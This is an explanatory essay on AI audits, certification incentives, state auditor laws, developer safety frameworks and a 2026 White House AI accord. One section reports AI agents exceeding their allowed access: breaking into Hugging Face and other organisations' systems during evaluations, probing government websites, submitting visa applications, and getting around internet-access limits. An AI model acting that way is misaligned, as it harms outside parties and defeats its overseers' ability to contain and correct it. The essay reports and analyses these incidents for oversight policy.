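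An honest and competent audit can also mislead people who assume it covers more than it does. The auditors may examine the flagship product while staff use a riskier version internally. The company may change a filter or connect the model to a new tool the week after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A company may also protect its public service but leave the model's weights exposed to thieves, who could then run the model without the safeguards the auditors tested. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

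They also want a certificate to lapse automatically when the conditions behind it change. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can safely last three years because an organisation's procedures change slowly. But the hiring tool's behaviour might change with every update, so a bias test from January would be weak evidence about the version that ranks applicants in June.

In January 2026, outside evaluators had much less access than had been proposed. They often had only a few days or weeks before a release, and rarely, if ever, saw training data or a model's internals. Some companies switched to weaker models without notice when their servers were busy, which could spoil a test in progress. Perhaps a few hundred people worldwide worked in dedicated safety evaluation. Developers took part voluntarily, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese systems that outsiders had tested before release.

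### The case for certifying results

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to go beyond procedures and test results, and make those results easy for buyers to compare. They start from George Akerlof's 1970 argument that used-car buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay extra for good ones, so sellers have little reason to offer them. Similarly, a supermarket chain can't tell which hiring-software company really tests for bias, so a company that does can't recover the cost. They cite a survey of 56 people working in venture capital, in which 73% agreed that firms with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

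Disclosure alone may not help much. A company that documents its tool's weaknesses gives competitors and potential plaintiffs material to use against it, a risk it can avoid by publishing nothing. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose an independent certificate with several tiers, like the four levels of LEED, a rating scheme for environmentally friendly buildings. The lowest tier would cover basic risk controls, and the higher tiers would require evidence that the system benefits people.

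One objection is that nobody yet knows how to measure what the scheme would certify. The paper argues that leading AI companies already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records, so certifiers only need to standardise and verify them. This works reasonably well for the lowest tier, but less well for the tiers that would make the scheme distinctive, since the paper says there are no mature and widely adopted measures of benefit. For the hiring tool, a certifier would need to know whether the chain hired better people than it would have without the tool, which would require assessing people whom the tool rejected and nobody ever employed.

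Another objection is that voluntary certification lacks regulation's democratic authority and power to compel companies. They answer that legislation is slow, and that certifiers can give buyers some information in the meantime. In their scheme, certification would rest on laws and standards, as it does in Agarwal and Nene's framework. That's a fair answer to the fear that certification would replace law, but companies might still use a voluntary certificate to argue that law is unnecessary.

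Papakonstantinou and colleagues think the most practical objection is that buyers might not care about the certificate, since procurement departments often choose on price or convenience. They agree with it, and conclude that the certificate must feed into purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' checks. They point to SOC 2, an independent audit of how service companies protect customer data, which spread because large customers demanded it from their suppliers. This suggests that a voluntary certificate needs a powerful buyer to demand it. A single supermarket might not have enough leverage, but a government buying software for its hospitals probably would.

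### Seals that attracted worse websites

Buyers' demand for a certificate can also backfire, because it gives untrustworthy companies a strong reason to get one, perhaps a stronger reason than companies that already have a good name. Benjamin Edelman, an economist then at Harvard, examined this in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009). Websites could buy a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier of its kind, which did little to verify how applicants behaved. Edelman compared sites that had the seal with others, using independent data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads.

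In SiteAdvisor's tests, about 5.4% of sites with the TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The gap remained among complex commercial sites, so it didn't arise merely because simple hobby pages rarely seek certification. Sites with a seal from BBBOnLine, a stricter scheme, were slightly more trustworthy than average. These are correlations at one point in time, and SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe never promised to check. Even so, shoppers would have been wrong to take the TRUSTe seal as a sign of safety.

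A little arithmetic shows how strict a certifier has to be. Let a be how many times more likely a bad company is to apply than a good one, and let s be the chance that a bad applicant passes divided by the chance that a good one does. Then

odds that a certified company is bad = odds that any company is bad × a × s.

A certificate is evidence that a company is good only if a × s is less than 1, where a is how many times as likely bad companies are to apply as good ones, and s is the bad companies' pass rate divided by the good companies' pass rate. If bad companies are four times as likely to apply, the certifier has to pass them less than a quarter as often as good ones. At exactly a quarter, the certificate carries no information. From Edelman's figures, a × s for TRUSTe was about 2.2.

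TRUSTe's later supervision was also weak. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped annual re-checks in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe settled. The proposed AI certificate therefore needs strict testing before it gains a reputation. A popular certificate with lenient tests could be worse than none, because Akerlof's problem would reappear among the certificate holders.

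### The customer who wants to pass

In most certification schemes, including ISO/IEC 42001, the company being examined chooses and pays its certifier, and it can switch to another next time. Even auditors who aren't corrupt may therefore give the benefit of the doubt to a client they want to keep.

McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 people in Ireland and Britain whose employers used AI in their core business. They worked in areas such as data analysis, cyber security and customer support. None worked in compliance, so most were describing audits from the company's side. Interviewees thought that paying auditors for certification created a conflict of interest. Some described auditors discussing their findings with the company before writing the official report for standards such as ISO 27001, which covers information security. This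 gave the company a chance to influence the findings before they were formally recorded.

Interviewees said that bonuses for company staff could depend on getting a certificate, which gave employees a reason to do the minimum or even lie. Interviewees also complained that auditors focused more on whether documents existed than on whether they were any good.

The evidence is suggestive but limited. Only two of the 15 interviewees, both in IT infrastructure or cyber security, mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own professional networks, and the interviews can't show how often auditors actually changed a finding. An early discussion with the client may also be harmless. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting companies correct factual errors in a draft, provided that the auditors record the company's comments and their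 own responses. The practice described in the interviews left no such record.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that an auditor's fee shouldn't depend on the result, that lead auditors shouldn't own shares in the company, and that people who move between auditors and AI companies should have to wait before working on the other side. In other fields, an auditor is considered too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. AI auditors may struggle to stay below that threshold because there are so few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay instead, and they make payment by someone other than the audited company a condition of AAL-3. They don't choose between these options because there is little evidence about how they work.

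### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays auditors comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants, randomly assigning 233 to a new arrangement and leaving the other 240 under the usual one.

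Under the new arrangement, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent technical staff did back-checks, revisiting a random subset of the plants to measure the same pollutants again. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the back-checks.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors often misreported pollution, and their readings clustered just below the legal limits. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings in the usual group falsely showed compliance. The new arrangement reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups and reported more truthfully only where the new rules applied, so it is unlikely that the improvement came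 from the experiment attracting more honest auditors.

Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, with emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the end of the experiment. The reduction came mainly from the plants that polluted most, probably because the regulator tended to punish only extreme violations and could now see who was committing them. The audits reduced pollution by giving better information to a regulator that could impose real penalties.

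Because the researchers changed everything at once, their comparison can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, back-checks and bonuses. Adopting only one of them might have a smaller effect or none. The study also covered only one state, where the existing system was unusually easy to corrupt, so better-supervised auditors elsewhere may have less room for improvement.

The setting also made audits easier to check than AI audits often are, because someone could return to the same chimney with another instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second team can back-check an AI audit if it can rerun the tests on the same version of the system, but there is often no legal limit to compare the results with. For the hiring tool, that team could score the same sample of CVs and compare its shortlisting gap with the first auditor's figure. Assigning auditors at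 random would be hard while only a handful of organisations can do the work. Paying them from a central fund looks easier to copy, since it requires only the fund and a rule about who contributes.

### Private certifiers for medical devices

Europe and the United States have long approved high-risk medical devices differently. In the United States, a public regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether they can go on sale. In Europe, manufacturers take them to private certifiers called notified bodies, which national authorities appoint and which compete for manufacturers' fees. TÜV Rheinland was acting as a notified body when it approved the breast implant company.

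*Comparison of rates of safety issues and reporting of trial outcomes for medical devices approved in the European Union and United States* (Thomas Hwang, Evgeny Sokolov, Jessica Franklin and Aaron Kesselheim, 2016) followed 309 heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved between 2005 and 2010. Of the 232 that European certifiers approved first, 62 (27%) later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) that the FDA approved first. After adjustment for other differences between the devices, the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for the Europe-first group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

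This fits the suspicion that private certifiers who compete for clients are more lenient, but it doesn't establish it, because European law at the time required less evidence than American law. For most high-risk devices, the FDA required evidence that they worked for patients, while in Europe it was often enough to show that they were safe and performed as the manufacturer intended. Even an incorruptible notified body applying the weaker standard would have approved more devices that later failed. Manufacturers may also have taken riskier devices to Europe first. Patients in Europe often got useful devices earlier, a benefit that recall figures don't capture.

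The study therefore can't separate the effect of private certification from the effect of a lower standard. For AI, comparing schemes by who runs them could be misleading. A demanding test by a private certifier could protect people better than a weak test by a public agency, although the Gujarat results suggest that the private certifier will be tempted to weaken it.

### New state laws on AI auditors

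Several American states have started to regulate the people who check AI systems. According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, Connecticut's governor signed a law in June 2026 that sets up a pilot programme for "independent verification organizations", which would assess whether AI systems meet goals set by the state. California followed on 9 September with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813's framework the first in the nation, although Connecticut's law was signed earlier.

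SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how AI auditors can earn the official title of independent verification organisation. The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to publish criteria and set up procedures for suspending auditors, for instance over conflicts of interest or misleading audit reports. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Designated organisations must report each year on their methods and any funding changes relevant to their independence. The first report can come no sooner than 12 months after designation, which could mean 2029.

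SB 813 does not require developers to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive. This gives a careful developer some reason to get audited, but a careless one can decline. The better companies could then be the ones that apply, unlike in the TRUSTe case, as long as the agency's criteria are strict enough that the title is not too easy to get.

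AB 1405 requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may offer or conduct a covered audit without registering. In SB 813, "covered AI audit" means an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must give the client a signed report, avoid financial interests that would impair their independence, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these duties under certain conditions because they already answer to their own board.

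Lawmakers weakened the independence rules in AB 1405 before passing it. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law forbids them to seek or accept a job with the client during the audit, and otherwise relies on the general ban on interests that impair their independence. An auditor could therefore apply for a job with the client soon after finishing the audit.

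Under SB 813, the audited company can still choose its auditor and pay a market rate, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rule prevents a company from making payment conditional on a favorable report, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to please the company. SB 813 also doesn't provide for anyone to repeat a sample of the audits, so the agency would mostly learn about a misleading report from a complaint or a later accident. The agency could add repeat audits itself, since the law sets only the minimum it must consider when writing its criteria.

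## Whether AI developers keep their own safety promises

Under SB 813, a developer can choose not to be audited. Its customers then depend on what it has promised and whether it keeps those promises. Suppose the hiring tool runs on a general-purpose model that the software company rents from a large AI developer. The supermarket chain has no contract with that developer and knows about its safety work only from what the developer publishes.

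### From promise to release

Self-regulation at a large developer usually starts with a public promise. The company turns the promise into a written policy, tests its models against the policy, decides whether to release them and publishes some of the results. It can break the promise at any of these steps, and different people can notice at each one.

Readers can spot a breach of a public promise only if the promise is specific. In 2023, AI companies told the White House that they would "generally" empower their trust and safety teams, advance privacy and protect children. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to score companies on this commitment but struggled to define what would fulfil it. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption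 on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. One capability in Meta's framework is breaking into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. If tests show that a model is close to a threshold like this, the developer should have certain safeguards ready, or stop until it does.

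At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 had done so and six others, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not. A weakened framework is harder to notice than a missing one, because outsiders have to compare the old and new versions, and companies often don't explain their changes. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and in August it published a final framework without them.

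Only a company's staff and any outside testers it invites can see whether it ran the tests properly. None of the 12 frameworks commits a company to letting outside testers write their reports without interference.

Even fewer people see the release decision. Ten of the 12 frameworks describe reasonably clearly how the company decides, but seven include almost nothing about who can challenge the decision. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews the evidence, but the company's leaders can decide without it. A board committee can review their decision, and the board can reverse it. Anthropic promised staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches, and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. If a company released a model despite a bad test result, outsiders would probably find out only if an employee spoke up.

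Outsiders can notice when a company fails to publish test results it promised to share. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's test results, although it had promised in its framework to share them. But if a company publishes a model card and leaves out one embarrassing test, outsiders are unlikely to know that the test took place.

The law has begun to attach penalties to some of these steps. California's SB 53, a separate law from SB 813, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues say it's still unclear what counts as a violation. Such fines also give companies a reason to promise less. Many frameworks already use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, which makes those commitments hard to violate.

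### Scores on the 2023 commitments

Sixteen companies signed the White House's 2023 AI commitments, seven that July, eight in September and Apple a year later. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company try to make their models misbehave (red-teaming), to protect model weights from theft, to reward people who report flaws, and to publish what their models can and can't do. The White House set up no way to check whether they kept these promises.

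Wang and colleagues, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford universities, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of them separately answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (76%) and settled the rest with their co-authors.

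The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, while Apple scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Membership may help companies keep their promises, but companies that already do this kind of work may also be more likely to join.

Some points were easy to get. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, but half of the 16 didn't make models that produce either. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

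Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that doesn't match the individual scores it reports.) Some of the 11 hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Others may not want to describe their defences to potential thieves. But for each of the three questions on this topic, at least one company had answered publicly, so the others could probably say something without helping an attacker.

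The scores in this study measure how much evidence of compliance each company has chosen to make public. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company that scored zero on any of the others could still have kept it. The scores also don't show whether signing changed what companies did, since OpenAI might have done the same things without the White House commitments.

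### Scores on safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI developers manage risk. They graded the text of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it's willing to accept. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving lower marks to "we may" than to "we will", and two other researchers reviewed the scores.

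Anthropic scored highest of the 12 companies with 34%, OpenAI scored 33% and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The benchmark comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, so it's more informative to compare the companies with one another than to read the scores as exam marks. A company that copied the best provision any of the 12 had on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore promise much more by adopting provisions that others already have.

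The gap was largest in governance, which covers who makes decisions, who checks them and who hears about problems. The median governance score was 20%, while a framework that copied the best existing provisions would score 75%. Seven frameworks scored zero on internal audit, although Microsoft's describes one. For some other problems, no company has much worth copying. For example, all 12 scored 10% or less on having a process to find kinds of risk that aren't already on their lists.

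SaferAI graded only what companies wrote, so a company that makes detailed promises and keeps them poorly can outscore one that does more but writes less. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The paper discloses this and publishes its reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42 was scored too generously. The ranking can also change with what is measured. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this study, but AI Lab Watch, a separate scorecard that considers more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

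### A panel's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge what companies do as well as what they write. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI. For the Summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, three of them Chinese, up to 3 June 2026. The evidence included company documents, benchmark results and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Seven experts graded each company from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

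Anthropic again got the highest overall grade and led in five of the six areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a C- in "existential safety", which concerns plans for keeping very powerful AI under control.

The panel included established researchers, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Several members, including Russell, have publicly warned about catastrophic risks from AI, and one, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Someone who thinks these risks are exaggerated would care much less about the existential safety grades. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the panel disagreed.

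This index relies less on disclosure than the other two assessments do, because its benchmark results don't depend on how a company describes itself. But the panel couldn't inspect the companies' internal records, and a company that answers the questionnaire fully gives the graders more evidence. All three assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI at or near the top. They may well be the most careful companies, but they may also score well partly because they publish a lot.

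### Promises to pause

A promise to stop developing a model until it's safe could set a developer back more than any other promise in its framework. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute's reviewers accused them of moving the goalposts, and thought this had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

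The companies that gave reasons mostly pointed to their competitors. Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and would announce the adjustment.

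The argument for these conditions is that if a careful company stops while its rivals continue, a less careful company will soon have the best model. This is reasonable for one company if its rivals would in fact continue. But if every company adopted Anthropic's condition, it would bind at most one company at a time, because only one can have a significant lead, and in a close race it would bind none. Four companies in a close race could then all continue, even if each would be willing to stop if the others did.

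To get out of this, each company would need to know whether its rivals had actually stopped, and it can't learn that from a published framework. A conditional promise to pause therefore depends on outside verification even more than an unconditional one does.

Companies can still pause training without having promised to. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would pause training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left the decision to the company alone.

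### Who found the agents

That pause followed a series of incidents in which AI agents reached computer systems outside the company running them. This kind of failure can harm someone outside the company, who may notice it, while a skipped internal test has no such victim.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack to the public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then investigated and published its own findings in August.

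Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest breach to April, so about three months passed before the public found out.

In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter critical of the large developers, reports that the agents had been probing government databases for months, including Australia's national healthcare system, and that agents had posted users' images on public websites without OpenAI's knowledge.

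In October, Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The incident prompted the first action of the White House's new AI task force. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told AI developers to report incidents.

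OpenAI and Anthropic published several of these accounts themselves, though no federal AI law required them to. This is probably the best evidence that self-regulation can work, but it is limited because outsiders can't count the incidents that a company missed or kept quiet. A company that monitored its agents badly would have a cleaner public record than one that looked carefully and reported what it found.

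The two companies in these incidents also had the highest scores for keeping their 2023 commitments. They may have had more incidents to report because their agents were more capable, or because they looked harder. Either way, a high score did not guarantee that a company could contain its agents.

AI Central reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over containment and disclosure in connection with the incidents, and plans to compel testimony from METR too. Companies may disclose fewer incidents if they conclude that disclosure leads to investigation. But investigators who never acted on disclosures would give companies little reason to prevent further incidents.

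### What companies can do that regulators can't

Developers know their own systems far better than regulators do. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* adds that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. Wang and colleagues criticise the 2023 commitments but also see advantages in voluntary measures, which let companies try different methods, use the same practices in several countries, and aim for something other than minimising their legal risk.

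Voluntary action can also be much faster. SB 813 became law in September 2026 and gives California until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify. Later in September 2026, six companies agreed at the White House to have outside auditors or evaluators, and they have since set themselves a deadline of 31 December 2026 to hire them. A legislature is unlikely to move that fast. But companies can withdraw a promise quickly, as happened with pledges to pause, while a legislature must vote to repeal a law.

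### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four main clauses describe what it calls layers of controls and audits. On 3 December, the companies met members of the White House task force and set dates for these layers, according to a White House statement cited in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (Reuters, published by CNA, 2026).

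| Layer | What each company agreed to in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; make sure they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
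| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have someone independent assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

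The clause on internal controls responds fairly directly to the agent incidents, but it doesn't specify how dangerous a model's abilities must be before the company has to act, so each company can decide that for itself. The internal team is a form of self-assessment. It could be useful if it reported to someone other than the executives who want to release the model, and the board committee is supposed to fill that role.

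The 2023 commitments already had outsiders try to make the models misbehave. The third clause goes further by having an outsider assess whether the company's own controls work. But an "auditor or evaluator" could be anything from a firm that reads a company's procedures to a laboratory that attacks its models. The company also chooses and pays the outsider, which risks leniency. The accord names no auditors and sets no testing method.

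The board committee has real power only if directors can overrule management. That may be difficult at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and could replace directors who resist him.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and acknowledged that writing these steps into law might make sense later. The accord isn't legally binding, and according to the National Law Review, it creates no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of checking compliance. None of the four clauses requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. Wang and colleagues had recommended that the public be able to verify future commitments, for example through a report on each commitment six months after signing.

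Supporters see the accord as a reasonable start. Zuckerberg called it a significant step that should give people more confidence, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The National Law Review calls the audit clause the most interesting part, because finance and other regulated industries already accept that management shouldn't be the only judge of its own controls. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) praises the accord's flexibility and the companies' freedom to choose their auditors. He suggests that the FTC could enforce the promises, since it can act against companies that mislead the public, as it did with TRUSTe.

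FTC enforcement would work best for plain factual claims. If a company announced that it had hired an independent auditor and hadn't, the FTC would have a strong case. Its case would be much weaker against a company whose controls turned out not to be "robust", the word the accord uses. Enforcement would also depend on the FTC's chairman, who leads the White House task force with the director of national intelligence (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). According to AI Central, he has described the large developers' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors, so he may not be eager to enforce their version of safety.

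Critics call the accord empty. Senator Elizabeth Warren said it was "a recipe for disaster". AI Central argues that every signatory already operates all four layers and that the companies had publicly asked for stricter rules weeks earlier. It also suspects that the signatories want the accord to become law because smaller competitors would then have to pay for similar controls and audits.

The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded don't fit well with the claim that every signatory already had all four layers. Of the six signatories' frameworks, only OpenAI's scored above 25% on having a board committee that oversees risk. OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia scored zero on internal audit. Some companies may have had such bodies without mentioning them, or created them since. Still, the accord seems to go further than what at least some signatories had put in writing. AI Central's complaint that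 the accord falls short of what the companies had demanded is stronger. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, had called for outside evaluators working inside the companies and for a slower pace of development.

Some criticism comes from auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter rules on who may do the work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also calls for rules on auditors, arguing that careful auditors need protection from competitors who do the job badly. Both auditors have a commercial interest, but the TRUSTe seals support their concern, because the certifier did little checking.

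Companies have to hire an auditor by the end of December, but they don't need minimum standards for their controls until the end of January. An auditor who starts on time may therefore have no fixed standards to audit against for the first month. A company could use that month to get expert help in writing demanding standards, or to learn what the auditor is likely to find and write standards it already meets.

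## How being monitored changes the will to comply

People who ask for auditors, board committees and legal standards usually assume that inspection won't make a developer do less for safety. O'Neill doubted this about teachers and nurses, but she argued from examples. Economists have tried to measure whether people who would have done more than the minimum do less once someone enforces it. This reaction is called control aversion, and the lost effort is called the "hidden cost of control". If people hold back a lot of effort, a trusted developer could build safer systems than an inspected one, which would be a much better argument for trust than the expense of audits.

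### A game about trust and minimums

The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published the best-known experiment on this in 2006, in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. It pairs two strangers, an "agent" who starts with 120 units of money and a "principal" who starts with none. The agent chooses how many units, x, to give up, and the experimenters double that amount, so the agent ends up with 120 − x and the principal with 2x. Giving money stands for effort at work, which benefits the employer more than it burdens the worker. An agent who gives 40 leaves both players with 80, and a purely selfish agent gives nothing.

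Before the agent chooses, the principal can either leave the choice free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 units, depending on the group. Standard economic theory predicts that the principal will always impose the minimum, because a selfish agent gives no more than required.

Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. With a minimum of 10, agents gave an average of 23 units when left free and 17.5 when controlled, so the principal earned 46 units by trusting them and 35 by controlling them. Kessler and Leider (2013) recount in *Finding the Cost of Control* that the loss was statistically significant when the minimum was low. When it was relatively high, the principal still earned slightly less by controlling, but the difference could have been chance.

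The height of the minimum matters because the minimum forces selfish agents to give something but also leads some generous agents to give less. Suppose that, without a minimum, four out of ten agents would give nothing and six would give 40. Any minimum annoys three of the six so much that they give only the minimum.

| Minimum | Four selfish agents give | Three annoyed agents give | Three unbothered agents give | Average |
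|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 19 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 26 |

A minimum of 5 is the worst choice in this invented group, because it extracts almost nothing from the selfish agents and still offends the others. More generally, let p be the share of agents who give nothing when free, q the share who fall from a generous amount g to the minimum m, and assume that everyone else ignores the minimum. Control pays when

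p × m > q × (g − m), or equivalently m > q × g / (p + q).

Here that means a minimum above about 17. The calculation assumes that a high minimum annoys no more people than a low one. But agents might resent a strict rule more, or they might find it less insulting than a token one that seems only to express suspicion.

If the same holds for AI developers, weak requirements are the most worrying, because a law that only requires a company to publish a safety document does little to constrain a careless company and might still offend a careful one.

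### What happened when others repeated it

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the low and medium versions of the game four times, with 476 students from different subject pools. They also found that agents held back when principals controlled them, but the loss was usually too small to significantly undermine the benefit of the minimum, so principals were generally no worse off for imposing it. An earlier version of the paper, with three repetitions and 364 students, was more critical of the original result, attributing it to the characteristics of Falk and Kosfeld's subjects.

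Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave their students the original study's questionnaire about how motivated people would feel in imagined work situations. Their answers resembled the original ones, but their behaviour in the game didn't. The researchers then had another 228 people play for a flat fee, so that nobody's choices affected what anyone earned. In this group, the hidden costs of control significantly outweighed its benefits. People seem to object to control more when objecting doesn't affect earnings. This is a reason to discount surveys in which professionals or companies predict that oversight would demotivate them.

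Some of the other attempts to repeat the result are weaker evidence against it than they seem. Kessler and Leider describe a 2007 experiment by Hagemann that found no significant loss from control. The drop was 5.3 units, almost the same as the 5.5 in the original, but Hagemann had only 30 agents in each group, too few to distinguish such a drop from chance. Hagemann's other finding casts more doubt on the original result. Free agents gave more when the instructions described the principal's option as the power to "force" them than when the wording was milder, so some of the generosity may have come from participants guessing what the experimenter wanted to see.

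Kessler and Leider studied when control backfires. They had 464 people at the University of Pennsylvania play a similar game 20 times with changing partners. Before learning who would be the agent, each pair could make a non-binding agreement that the agent would give 40 units. In the basic version, the principal could then impose a minimum of only 4 units.

Among pairs who had made the agreement, agents gave 28.9 units on average without the minimum and 23.7 with it. That drop was borderline when the researchers compared individuals (p = 0.10), though they describe the overall pattern as robust. Among pairs with no agreement, most agents gave almost nothing anyway, and the minimum raised the average. Kessler and Leider concluded that control harmed the principal only when four conditions held together:

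- The agent already felt bound by a norm of high effort.
- One side imposed the control on the other.
- The control was too weak to force much effort.
- The agent didn't impose control on others when playing the principal.

In one version, control applied only if both players asked for it before they knew who would be the agent. This removed the harm, and principals did better with control than without it. People evidently mind a restriction less if they helped choose it and it could have applied to either side.

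### Why control might put people off

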